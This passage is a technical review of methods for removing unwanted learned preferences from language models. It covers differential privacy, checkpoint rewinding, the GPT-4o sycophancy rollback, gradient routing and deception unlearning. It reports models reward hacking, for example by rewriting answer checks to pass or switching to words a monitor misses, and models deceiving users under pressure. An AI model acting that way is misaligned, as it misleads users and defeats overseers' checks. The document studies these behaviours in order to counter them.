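A developer who can predict which records will need to be removed can avoid much of the retraining that random shards would require. Bourtoule and colleagues suggest putting the records people are most likely to withdraw into a few small shards. For preferences, a developer could group comparisons by annotator, by collection date or by the quality they were meant to teach. If every comparison about playfulness were in one shard, removing them all would mean retraining only one model. But the preference for goblins was a surprise, and a developer who had expected it could have filtered the data before training.

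### Capping each record's influence

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can change the model, which makes removing a record unnecessary rather than faster. Bourtoule and colleagues object that each record still has some influence, and that a bound of zero would prevent the model from learning anything. This objection is not decisive here, because anyone who accepts an (ε, δ) certificate has already accepted a small remaining influence.

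*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies the idea to preference comparisons. The method protects the whole record (prompt, both responses and the choice) and adds noise only while training the reward model. The noise must be large enough to mask the largest effect a single comparison can have. For a linear reward model with features of bounded length, the gradient from one comparison has a fixed maximum size. Gradients in policy training have no such limit, because they contain the slope of log π(y|x), which can become arbitrarily large when a response is very unlikely. The developer would have to clip those gradients, which distorts training.

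In their policy, an unmodified reference model writes N candidate answers to each prompt, and the private reward model picks the one it scores highest. The comparisons affect the output only through the reward model, so its privacy guarantee covers the whole system. Removal would also be easy without any privacy noise, because no policy weights depend on the comparisons. A developer could retrain the linear head without the forget set and swap it in. The drawback is that the system must generate N answers for every one that a user sees.

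Cho and Sun trained a linear reward head on the frozen features of the small model Gemma-2B-IT, then tested the reward model on 8,000 held-out comparisons from Anthropic-HH. It picked the preferred answer 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. Two methods that add noise to policy training scored 52% to 53%, barely better than guessing, but those scores came from the policy's probabilities rather than a reward model.

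These guarantees are for one comparison, and they weaken for groups. Each of m removals can change the probability of any set of models by a factor of up to e^ε, and the factors multiply, so the guarantee for the group is mε. The slack δ grows even faster, to

δ · (e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Cho and Sun's strictest setting is ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001. By this formula, the slack then passes 1 at 23 comparisons, and the guarantee no longer rules anything out. More careful accounting extends the range, but it stays far below a thousand comparisons.

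The developer could instead choose a much smaller ε from the start. For a total of ε = 1 over a thousand comparisons, each one needs ε = 0.001. Cho and Sun prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it is

(1/β) · (d/n + d/(n²ε²)),

where d is the number of features. The first term is the ordinary error from having limited data, and the second is the cost of privacy. Their ratio is 1/(nε²). With n = 100,000 comparisons and ε = 0.5, privacy adds a negligible 0.004% to the bound. With ε = 0.001, the privacy term is ten times as large as the ordinary error.

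More data would reduce that drawback, but differential privacy would still limit wanted and unwanted preferences alike. If no group of a thousand comparisons can noticeably change the reward model, then a thousand comparisons that favour goblins can't teach it to reward goblins, but it also can't learn to reward correct arithmetic if only a thousand comparisons favour it.

Whether the guarantee helps remove a preference therefore depends on the unit it protects. One natural choice is the annotator. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) protects all m choices made by one person and treats the prompts and responses as public. The simplest way to protect the choices is to flip some of them at random. To guarantee ε for the whole person, this method allots only ε/m to each choice and leaves it unflipped with probability σ(ε/m).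 At ε = 1, someone who made one choice has it recorded correctly 73% of the time. For someone who made 100, each choice is recorded correctly 50.25% of the time, barely better than chance. Under this scheme, the bound on the reward model's error grows with the square root of m, even though each annotator supplies more data.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging each person's gradients, removing outliers, and adding noise based on how closely the averages agree. Their error bound then falls as m grows. This gives meaningful protection against a preference that comes from one eccentric annotator. It would not stop a preference that hundreds of annotators share, and a liking for playful answers is probably widely shared.

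Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan (2023), in *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback*, protect a narrower unit, the recorded choice alone. They find that accuracy falls much less if a trusted party collects the true choices and adds noise later than if each choice is randomised at the source. Protecting only the choice means that the model would be about the same if the annotator had picked the other answer, which is different from the record never having existed.

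At the other extreme, the unit could be a whole reward term, such as OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy style, which is what a developer would want to remove. But a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for the term would mean that training with or without it produces almost the same distribution of models. The term could not have taught playfulness either, so there would have been no reason to include it.

### Rewinding to a saved checkpoint

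Saved checkpoints let the developer train normally and do the work of removal only when it is needed. *Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) turns this into a certified method for non-convex losses. The developer trains for T steps of gradient descent on all the data, saves the weights K steps before the end, and adds Gaussian noise to the final weights before using them. To remove a forget set, the developer loads the checkpoint, runs K steps on the retain set, and adds fresh noise.

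The proof compares this with training on the retain set from the start. During the first T − K steps, the two runs drift apart, because one of them uses the forget set. After the rewind, both follow the same loss, but they start from different points, and on a non-convex loss that difference can grow. Mu and Klabjan assume that the gradient of any single example has length at most G and changes at a rate of at most L as the weights move. With step size η and a forget set of m examples out of n, the noise they need is

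σ = (2mG/(Lnε)) · h(K) · √(2 log(1.25/δ)),

where

h(K) = ((1 + ηLn/(n − m))^(T−K) − 1) · (1 + ηL)^K.

The first factor of h(K) bounds the drift before the checkpoint, and the second bounds how much the later steps can magnify it. When K = T, the developer retrains completely and needs no noise.

The powers in this formula make the bound very pessimistic. Suppose training takes 1,000 steps, L and G are both 1, the step size is 0.01, and the developer removes 1% of the data at ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001. The bound allows any gap between the runs to grow by about 1% per step, which compounds to a factor of more than 20,000.

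| Share of training repeated | Noise σ added to every weight |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 |
| 90% | 1,170 |
| 99% | 174 |
| 99.9% | 18 |
| 100% | 0 |

In one set of tests, Mu and Klabjan used far less noise, a fixed σ = 0.01, for their method and two other certified methods. One experiment trained an image network with 11 million weights to classify the gender of 100 celebrities, then removed about 2% of the data, all from a few of them. Even this little noise reduced accuracy. After repeating 74% of training, the model scored 0.953 on test images (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing), compared with 0.984 after full retraining without noise.

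The model's score on the removed celebrities fell from 0.999 to 0.900 after rewinding, while full retraining gave 0.946. The rewound model was worse on those people than a model that had never seen them, probably because of the noise. Mu and Klabjan also tried to detect the removed people by comparing the outputs of the old and new models. This attack scored 0.72 against the rewound model and 0.81 against the fully retrained one. Full retraining removes the data completely, so the attack must partly be detecting something other than leftover traces of it, and Mu and Klabjan warn that such attacks are an imperfect measure.

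The theorem also requires every training step to use the whole dataset, which is unrealistic for a large model. The proof in *Descend or Rewind?* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) covers training on small random batches, but the noise level grows in proportion to 1/δ, so δ = 0.0001 multiplies it by 10,000. The results are better for convex losses, where the gap grows only in proportion to the number of steps before the checkpoint. With a penalty on large weights, as in the linear reward model, the number of steps to repeat eventually stops growing as the original training gets longer.

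Rewind-to-Delete includes a way to reconstruct a checkpoint that nobody saved, but this doesn't seem to remove the need for planning. The developer can in principle work backwards from the final weights, solving for the weights before each step. This requires plain gradient descent with a small enough step size, and doing the same for ordinary training would require a record of the random batches.

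This method adds noise only to hide drift from before the checkpoint. If training first used the forget set after the checkpoint, there is no drift to hide, because the checkpoint is exactly what training without the forget set would have produced. The developer can then continue training from it without adding noise or making assumptions about the loss. Reward preferences often fit this case, since reinforcement learning comes late in the pipeline.

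### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI relied on this property when an update to GPT-4o went wrong in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

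The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed this reward had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included fresher data and changes to the use of memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the shift once they were combined. It believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

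The rollback did not require anyone to determine which change was to blame. The older weights existed before the update's training began, so that training could not have influenced them. In the certificate's terms, ε and δ are both zero for every signal the update introduced, including signals that have no forget set, such as a written standard applied by a grader.

A rollback can't be selective. When OpenAI rolled back an update to remove flattery, it also lost whatever the update had improved. The restored version kept everything it had learned in earlier training, including any milder tendency to flatter. Some unwanted preferences are older than the last checkpoint, so rolling back to it wouldn't remove them.

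A developer who wants to keep the improvements can return to the checkpoint and repeat the later training without the faulty reward. This would still give exact removal, but the later someone notices the problem, the more training the developer has to repeat. OpenAI needed three days with GPT-4o and had a tested replacement available. With the goblins, it found the cause only after several model releases, so returning to a clean checkpoint would have meant repeating months of other work.

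### Giving a signal its own parameters

A rollback would be less wasteful if the developer could undo one signal and keep the rest. Gradient routing is meant to allow this by controlling which parameters each training example can change. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use it to make knowledge of an unwanted topic removable by reserving a small part of the network for that topic. Examples labelled as that topic update only the reserved part. For examples known to be harmless, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Examples that could be either train the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

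Reserving part of the network for unwanted data tolerates labeling mistakes better than filtering does, which is its main advantage. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish, then tried to remove the Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish stories still mostly updated the reserved part, which already handled Spanish. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This trend is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

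In a larger test, a 254-million-parameter model was trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the topic to remove. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%. After removal, the model needed 92 million tokens (word pieces) of biology text to regain its former level. A model that had never seen the biology articles needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a standard method of unlearning after training, needed 13 million.

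Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, apply the method to reinforcement learning, where reward preferences come from. They study reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the developer did not intend. They freeze a trained model and attach two adapters, which are small sets of extra neurons in every layer. A monitor checks the model's answers for hacks and flags any it finds. Unflagged answers update both adapters, while flagged answers update only the "forget" adapter, at double strength. Some further training uses only the "retain" adapter, so that the model will still work when the developer deletes the "forget" adapter.

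In one of Ward and colleagues' toy tasks, the unwanted behaviour closely resembles a verbal tic. A small model answers simple questions and earns 1 point for a correct answer. On questions about colour, it also earns 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". When Ward and colleagues subtracted points for flagged words, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently. Gradient routing prevented this kind of evasion in all six toy tasks, and it suppressed forms of hacking that the monitor couldn't detect. In these tasks, though, they also penalised flagged answers when training the retain adapter alone, so routing was not the only cause of these results.

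The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles where the model also returns the code that checks its answer. The model can cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, which the monitor catches, or by deleting a rule from the check, which the monitor misses. With a penalty for flagged answers, the model stopped using the first trick but used the second on about 26% of puzzles. With gradient routing, it used the first trick on up to 38% of puzzles before the forget adapter was deleted. After the deletion, hacking of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The separation during training mattered, because deleting an adapter without having routed the updates left hacking at about 22%.

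Separation is much harder to impose on a model that has already learned the unwanted material. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous biology knowledge into removable "experts", sections of a network that process only some of the text. Gradient masking like that used by Shilov and colleagues keeps new knowledge out of the original experts but doesn't remove what they already contain. Two further mechanisms helped, but after the new experts were deleted, the remaining parameters still accounted for 30.5 to 36.6 points of the score on a test of hazardous biology. A separate clean-up step then removed those points. This is good evidence for setting up the separation before the model learns material that may later need to be removed.

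Good separation of behaviour is still not a certificate of removal. In Ward and colleagues' main method, both adapters are active when the model writes its practice answers, so the forget adapter influences which answers the retain adapter learns from, even if the monitor never makes a mistake. Deleting the forget adapter can end the hacking while the remaining weights still depend on the flagged answers. Shilov and colleagues' method has the same problem, because the reserved part is active while uncertain examples train the rest of the network.

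A stricter version could close this gap. A developer would freeze the base model, train one adapter for each reward signal in isolation, and combine the adapters only at the end. Deleting one adapter would then leave exactly the model that the other signals would have produced alone. In effect, this is Bourtoule and colleagues' sharding with one shard per signal. The combined model would probably perform worse, because adapters trained apart can't adjust to one another. The GPT-4o update shows how changes that look good separately can go wrong together.

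This arrangement would have worked for the goblin preference, even though nobody foresaw it. OpenAI had a separate reward for the Nerdy style, so an isolated adapter for that reward would have learned the preference for goblins along with the playfulness. Deleting the adapter would have removed both, and OpenAI would only have needed to keep the rewards separate, without predicting which habits they would teach. The protection would end once the shared weights were trained on answers generated with the adapter on.

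## The case for testing the behaviour instead of the data history

Every method so far requires the developer to know something about how training went: which comparisons taught the preference, which checkpoint came before it, or which adapter learned it. A different view is that this history doesn't matter for safety. Users are protected if the model no longer flatters anyone and doesn't easily start again, whatever data it once learned from. A proof about that data doesn't help them if the model still flatters them.

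In the goblin case, testing the model's behaviour could have caught a habit that survived through recycled answers in OpenAI's fine-tuning data. This also works when the reward was a written standard with no records to delete, or when a habit came from several sources and nobody can say how much each contributed.

A certificate of removal does have two advantages over a behavioural test. First, it compares the model with a retrained one, which provides a standard for what the model should do instead of the unwanted behaviour. Testers have to choose that standard themselves. Second, it covers properties that nobody thought to test, while a behavioural test supports conclusions only about the kinds of input sampled.

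### Deception as a link from context to behaviour

Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, try to remove deception, which they define as asserting something the model does not hold true. To find out what a model holds true, they ask it the same question without pressure. One of their models, asked which Australian town the Japanese bombed in February 1942, answered Darwin. They then added a system prompt stating that the model's most important objective was to keep the user happy by agreeing. When the user guessed Sydney, the model replied that this was correct.

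Most unlearning methods for language models aim to remove facts, but here the model needs to know about Darwin to answer honestly. Making a single sentence less likely wouldn't work either, because the false answer is different for every question. The developer has to break the link between a kind of context and a kind of answer. A preference for mentioning goblins under the Nerdy prompt is a link of the same kind, although OpenAI's model also mentioned them without the prompt.

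Tang and Khanna therefore build a "contrastive forget set". Each entry contains a question x, a context c⁺ that creates pressure, a neutral context c⁻, and the model's own answers in both. An entry qualifies only if the model answers honestly in the neutral context and deceptively under pressure. In most entries, the pressure comes from the instruction to agree with the user. The rest come from MASK, a benchmark whose system prompts often give the model a role with a reason to lie, such as public relations for a drug company. QwQ-32B yielded 2,760 entries, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (R1 below) yielded 1,359. Both are open models with 32 billion parameters.

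This "forget set" is not one in the sense a certificate requires, because its entries are outputs of the finished model, which never trained on them. Removing them would leave the training data unchanged, so there is no smaller dataset to retrain on and no retrained model to use in the comparison that ε and δ describe. Tang and Khanna instead take the original model's answers without pressure as the reference for how the model should answer under pressure.

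### Suppression, distillation and PACT

One way to use these entries is to make the deceptive answers less likely. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a common unlearning method, does this by minimising

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · r), where r = log π(y_D | x, c⁺) − log π₀(y_D | x, c⁺).

y_D is the recorded deceptive answer, π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The loss approaches zero as y_D becomes less likely, whatever answer replaces it. On R1, NPO only halved the rate of deception, from 50.4% of held-out questions to 25.0%. On QwQ the rate fell from 66.6% to 2.5%, but most of the answers still flagged kept the flattering tone and dropped only the false claim. One read, "your intuition is *so close* to the truth!" A developer who wanted to remove flattery would count such answers as failures.

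Another way is distillation. The developer takes the reasoning and honest answer the model gave in the neutral context and trains the model to produce both under pressure. This nearly eliminated deception, but it had a side effect that Tang and Khanna call context blindness. The model had written its honest reasoning without seeing the system prompt, so it learned to behave as if there were no system prompt. QwQ's rate of obeying an instruction never to use commas fell from 100% to 20%. Standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge didn't detect the damage because they don't use system prompts.

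Their own method, pressure-aware counterfactual training (PACT), keeps the honest answer y_H and its reasoning t_H but puts a short acknowledgement a in front of the reasoning. The acknowledgement notes that the system prompt asks for agreement and that the user suggests Sydney, then resolves to work out the answer on its merits. The loss for one step is

L = −log π(a + t_H, y_H | x, c⁺) − λ · log π(u | s, q).

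The second term preserves legitimate uses of the system prompt. In it, s is a harmless system prompt (a formatting rule, a persona or a secret to keep), q is a user's question, and u is the original model's response. Tang and Khanna set λ to 1, so both terms have equal weight.

| Model and method | Deceptive answers | Secrets kept, of 30 | System-prompt rules obeyed | Reasoning that mentions the user |
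|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, original | 66.6% | 27 | 94.2% | 99.8% |
| QwQ, NPO | 2.5% | 18 | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| QwQ, distillation | 0.7% | 2 | 74.8% | 34% |
| QwQ, PACT | 1.0% | 28 | 93.6% | 99.4% |
| R1, original | 50.4% | 28 | 82.4% | 91.1% |
| R1, NPO | 25.0% | 25 | 82.6% | 76% |
| R1, distillation | 2.5% | 2 | 54.8% | 14% |
| R1, PACT | 2.5% | 25 | 81.4% | 97.8% |

PACT removes about as much deception as distillation while keeping nearly all of the model's attention to context. It needs both terms to do this. Without the second term, QwQ kept only 9 secrets, and without the acknowledgement, only 40% of its reasoning mentioned the user. The deception rates depend on an AI judge, and no human study checked its verdicts.

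PACT also made QwQ less likely to accept correct suggestions, which Tang and Khanna did not set out to do. When QwQ didn't know an answer and the user suggested the correct one, the original model agreed 82% of the time and the PACT model 30%. They regard this as an acceptable change of policy, since a model that can't tell a right suggestion from a wrong one has no belief of its own to report, but another developer might call it damage. A model retrained without the unwanted training would show how often it defers in such cases, but there is no such model here.

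The choice of replacement behaviour also matters when a model is trained to forget facts. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, trained small models to forget particular subjects, using four different rewards. On a model with 3 billion parameters, all four improved the score on a standard forgetting benchmark, but a developer could not have told from that score how differently the resulting models behaved. The model rewarded for useful general answers gave helpful information about the broader topic on a median of 98% of held-out questions, compared with 7% for the model rewarded for refusing, which refused or avoided the subject on practically all the questions.

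### How quickly the deception returns

A behaviour can be absent from a model's answers and still be easy to bring back. A relearning test checks for this by briefly fine-tuning the model on examples of the removed behaviour. Tang and Khanna have in mind someone who downloads an open model and wants to undo the unlearning. Each step of their test trains the model on one deceptive answer, either from the forget set or to a question that no method had used. The table also includes a hardened version of distillation, described below. The table's figures come from a text-matching program, before the judge set aside honest errors, so the starting rates are slightly higher than in the previous table.

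| Model and method | Before | After 10 forget-set examples | After 10 new examples | After 25 forget-set examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ, distillation | 1.1% | 65.2% | 78.8% | 85.7% |
| QwQ, PACT | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% | not tested |
| QwQ, hardened distillation | 3.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 85.7% |
| R1, distillation | 4.9% | 82.5% | 80.6% | 56.3% |
| R1, PACT | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% | not tested |
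| R1, hardened distillation | 7.8% | 10.7% | 9.7% | 24.3% |

On the same questions, the original models had deception rates of 71.1% (QwQ) and 63.1% (R1). Ten steps therefore restored most of the deception in the PACT models, and on R1 made it more common than in the original model.

Ten examples might teach any model to deceive like this, in which case fast relearning would show only how easy the behaviour is to teach, not what the unlearning left behind. As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten forget-set examples to the original models and looked only at questions on which those models had not given in to the user. Afterwards QwQ gave in on 44% of these questions and R1 on 31%. The PACT models reached 59% and 79% with the same examples.

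The control is good evidence of a leftover tendency in R1, where the gap is 48 percentage points, and weaker evidence in QwQ, where it is 15. Even the R1 result is hard to interpret. The original model had resisted pressure on the control questions, so it may have been more confident in those answers and harder to sway. And when the original R1 received the same ten examples, its rate over all questions was 66%, well below the PACT model's 79%, so the examples must have done more than restore the old behaviour. A better control would be a model that never had the tendency, like the model in Shilov and colleagues' experiment that was never trained on the biology articles. For a reward preference, this would mean training a second policy without the reward.

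Tang and Khanna also examined the distilled models' internal activations. A simple classifier could still use them to tell pressured prompts from neutral ones at least 93% of the time. In a late layer, the unlearning had pushed the activations for pressured prompts in the opposite direction. Tang and Khanna suggest that a few training steps can cancel this correction, which is plausible. But the classifier result alone doesn't indicate leftover deception, because an honest model that reads its system prompt would also represent the difference between pressured and neutral prompts.

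If a company keeps its model's weights private, outsiders can't run this attack, but the company's own later training might have the same effect. A hundred steps of training on honest answers to related questions barely changed the distilled models, which is reassuring. The goblin case is more worrying because OpenAI's later fine-tuning data contained examples of the habit itself, so the model could have relearned it without an attack. However, a few bad examples mixed into a large dataset may have less effect than ten in a row.

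Hardening trains the model against a simulated attack. At each step, Tang and Khanna simulate 16 training steps by an attacker, then adjust the weights so that the model would still answer honestly afterwards. Both hardened models withstood ten examples, but the attack succeeded completely on QwQ with 25 and on R1 with 50. Hardening also made context blindness worse, and only 7% of QwQ's reasoning and 4% of R1's mentioned the user. Tang and Khanna have not yet combined hardening with PACT.

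### RepSelect and the directions that relearning recovers

*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) offers an explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. When a developer trains a model to make a set of texts less likely, the gradient is strongest along directions that many of the texts share. In texts about dangerous viruses, these directions represent general features, such as the topic of viruses or common words like "the". More specific facts lie along many weaker directions. An attacker who fine-tunes on similar texts mostly moves the weights along the strong directions, which reverses the unlearning. Ordinary text also uses those directions, so editing them damages the model's general ability.

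They measured this overlap in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The attacker's change to the weights had 34% of its squared size in the 50 strongest directions, compared with 33% to 41% for standard unlearning methods and about 6% for RepSelect.

RepSelect filters the gradient before using it. A model may rarely show an unwanted tendency by default, so Sondej and colleagues first train a temporary adapter on the forget set to bring it out. They then add up the gradient over the whole set for each weight matrix and split it into separate directions:

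G = Σ σᵢ · uᵢvᵢᵀ,

where σᵢ is the strength of direction i. For the 512 strongest directions, the filter replaces σᵢ with σ_min²/σᵢ, where σ_min is the strength of the weakest of them. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, the filter leaves it with a tenth of the weakest one's strength. The developer then discards the adapter and updates the weights once with the filtered gradient.

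Any method can suppress a behaviour by damaging the model, so Sondej and colleagues hold every method to the same limit on disruption. They stop unlearning before the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text differ from the original model's by more than 0.01 in KL divergence, which corresponds to an increase of about 0.4% in loss on that text.

One of their five tests concerns sycophancy and uses a dataset that pairs each prompt with a flattering reply and an impartial one. RepSelect unlearned 250 flattering replies, and an attacker then fine-tuned all of the model's weights for ten passes over 250 others. The test measured the probability the model gave to the flattering replies on 200 held-out prompts, and counted the attacker's best result.

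Across all five tests and three model families, Sondej and colleagues report that RepSelect reduced the post-attack probability of unwanted answers 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method. They show the sycophancy results only in bar charts. The tables list the sizes of the sycophancy datasets and figures for the temporary adapter, which lowered Llama's loss on the flattering replies from 2.05 to 1.33. This drop is evidence that the first step brings out flattery, but it doesn't show that the flattery stays away after unlearning.

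The headline figure is easy to misread because it is a ratio between two reductions. On dangerous biology questions, the average probability of the correct answer after the attack was 16.8% for the original Llama, 14.8% after NPO and 3.8% after RepSelect. RepSelect's 13-point reduction is 6.5 times NPO's 2-point reduction. If the best rival had lowered the probability by only 0.1 points, a 4-point reduction would count as 40 times better.

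Results for the other behavioural test, on replies that encourage animal abuse, are much weaker than those for biology. Under an attack tailored to RepSelect, the harmful replies had a per-token probability of 0.138 on Llama, compared with 0.165 for the original model under the same attack. On Qwen3.5-9B, the older method RMU did better than RepSelect, with 0.048 against 0.102. The tailored attack was also weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, which raised RepSelect's figure on Llama to 0.178. So the evidence that filtering makes removal durable is strong for facts but still weak for tendencies such as flattery.

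The sycophancy test also measures the probability a model assigns to particular flattering texts that it did not write. A model could assign those texts a lower probability and still flatter people in its own words. For biology, Sondej and colleagues checked the answers the model generated itself and found a smaller improvement over rival methods. They report no such check for sycophancy.

### What a clean test proves

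Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts independently from a fixed distribution, runs the model once on each, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. At p = 0.1% that is 0.999^3000 ≈ 5%, and at any higher rate it is smaller. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n.

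This argument requires no assumptions about the model, so it holds even for a deep network with a non-convex loss trained on unrecorded data. That is a considerable advantage over the proofs for data removal. It also makes weak tests easy to spot. The forum author asked GPT-5.5 about fantasy and adventure ten times and saw no goblins, but could conclude only that fewer than 26% of answers to that question would mention one.

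The bound applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about 75 from it. If none of the 3,000 mentioned a goblin, the bound would be 0.1% for all traffic but 3.9% for Nerdy users alone. The test would also provide almost no evidence about a behaviour that appears only after a phrase used in one in a million prompts.

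Tang and Khanna's tests on new kinds of pressure illustrate how much the distribution matters. Distillation reduced QwQ's deception to 0.7% on held-out questions mostly of the kind it had trained on. On new MASK questions where a persona gave the model a reason to misstate facts, the rate fell only from 44% to 21%. In a simulated trading job, distillation reduced illegal trades, but the models that still made them concealed them as often as before.

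The trials also have to be independent. If the developer tests 100 prompts 30 times each, and the model always fails on some prompts and never on others, the 3,000 trials count as only 100 independent ones and the bound is 3%. The developer must also draw new prompts after the last change to the model, because repeatedly fixing failures and rerunning the same test until it passes proves very little. Sondej and colleagues tuned every method against its score on the held-out examples, which is a fair way to compare methods but can't support a bound of this kind.

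### What a behavioural certificate would have to state

A certificate built on such tests would have to state where the prompts came from, what counts as a failure, the highest failure rate it allows, the confidence level, and how much further training the guarantee covers. A certificate for flattery might state, with 95% confidence, that the model endorses a user's false claim in fewer than 0.1% of answers to prompts drawn from last month's traffic. It might also state that the rate stays below 5% after ten steps of fine-tuning on flattering examples at a given learning rate.

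Failure is hard to define. Some users ask about goblins, so even a model without the preference should sometimes mention them, and the certificate would need that model's rate as a reference. Detectors can also miss failures. Tang and Khanna checked 60 answers from the original models that their text-matching program had passed, and found that 25 were deceptive. If a detector catches only 80% of failures, 3,000 trials with no detected failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the developer has to know the 80% figure to make the correction.

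The developer can sample further training runs in the same way as prompts. They could repeat the relearning test 59 times, drawing ten new examples each time. If every run stayed below the limit, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such runs would exceed it, since 0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%. One evaluation took Tang and Khanna 35 to 50 minutes, so 59 would take about two days on the same hardware.

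Attackers, however, choose their methods deliberately. Deception in the hardened QwQ model stayed at 4.0% when the attacker used the learning rate the model had trained against, but rose to 72.9% when the attacker tripled that rate. Small technical choices can also hide a weakness. When Tang and Khanna merged the distillation adapter into QwQ's weights before the attack, ten examples brought deception to only about 3%, compared with 65% when they attacked the adapter directly. With 25 examples, deception in the merged model reached 88%. A developer who tested only the merged model with ten examples would have concluded that the removal was robust.

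Where a data certificate is available, it covers all of these attacks as long as the attacker doesn't have the old weights, because fine-tuning is a form of post-processing. The retrained model might itself learn the behaviour from ten examples, in which case the certificate would not prevent the behaviour from returning. But with small ε and δ, the model's earlier training on the deleted data would give the attacker almost no advantage.

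## The case that a learned preference cannot be separated from the rest of the model

Even a perfect removal method needs someone to choose the forget set, and it can change the model only as much as that data did. Sceptics such as Barez and colleagues argue that values emerge from a model's broader knowledge, which makes targeted removal an unreliable way to change them. They call privacy the most viable use of unlearning because in that case the developer knows exactly which records to delete.

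They also describe a scale of difficulty. The easiest targets are single records that a developer can identify. Knowledge that many records share is harder to remove, as is knowledge that is harmful only in some contexts. The hardest targets are abilities that arise when a model combines several skills, where no particular examples are responsible. A reward preference could fall almost anywhere on this scale. One annotator's eccentric taste is close to a deletable record, while a habit of telling people what they want to hear may draw on much of what the model has learned about people.

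Barez and colleagues review other people's work and don't themselves test the claim that a learned preference can't be separated from the rest of the model. That claim depends on three narrower ones: that developers can't find the data responsible for the preference, that other data would sustain the behaviour even if they could, and that training teaches something more general than the signal rewarded.

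### Tracing a preference to its comparisons

Liu and colleagues have to find the offending comparisons before their method can unlearn them from the reward model. They start from one bad answer and assume that the policy gave it because the reward model scored it highly. They then look for comparisons whose feature differences zᵢ resemble the answer's own feature vector φ(x, y). Even the nearest comparison may be a poor match, so they look for a group that blends to give the vector exactly:

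φ(x, y) = Σ ωᵢzᵢ, where the weights ωᵢ are at least zero and add up to 1.

If no blend of the training data gives φ, the method uses the closest vector that some blend does give. Many groups of comparisons may blend to give that vector, and the goal is to find the group whose members lie nearest to it. Checking every group would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with the nearest comparison and adds others until a blend of them gives the vector.

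When the reward is linear, the bad answer's score is then a weighted average of the margins by which the recorded winners beat the losers. This equation holds for any reward weights w, including those of a reward model that never trained on these comparisons. So the method finds comparisons that resemble the bad answer, but it doesn't show whether they caused its score. The direct check would be to retrain the reward model without them and see whether the score falls.

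For a linear reward model, the influence function gives an estimate that is at least about causes. Let v be the change in an answer's features when it gains a goblin, so that the goblin bonus is w · v. Removing comparison i changes this bonus by approximately

−(1 − σ(w · zᵢ)) · (v · H⁻¹zᵢ),

leaving out a small term from the penalty on large weights. A developer can compute this for every comparison and rank them. The ranking helps if a few comparisons dominate, but it can't tell a biased choice from a fair one.

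Suppose 30,000 comparisons each pair an answer that has some habit with an otherwise identical answer that doesn't. Annotators who don't care about the habit supplied 20,000 of these and split evenly. A biased source supplied the other 10,000 and always chose the answer with the habit. The 20,000 records in which the habit won all have the same features and therefore the same estimated influence. The developer could not pick out the 10,000 from the biased source without knowing who supplied each record.

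The developer could instead delete any 10,000 of the records in which the habit won, which would also remove the bonus. But to arrive at that number, the developer must first decide how often fair annotators would choose the habit, so the deletion rebalances the data to get a chosen result. A certificate would still be valid, but it would compare the model with one trained on a dataset the developer had arranged.

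The records may sometimes contain no visible sign of the preference. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can pass from a judge model to a policy through the judge's scores, in experiments where the policy writes only numbers or syllables. For one pair of traits, involving elephants and tigers, a filter blocked "el", the first word piece of "elephant", and in one case rejected more than 2,000 number lists because they had reached "eleven". The trait signal in these experiments was small, but a developer who searched such records for elephants, as OpenAI searched its data for goblins, would find nothing to delete.

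### Finding only some of the data

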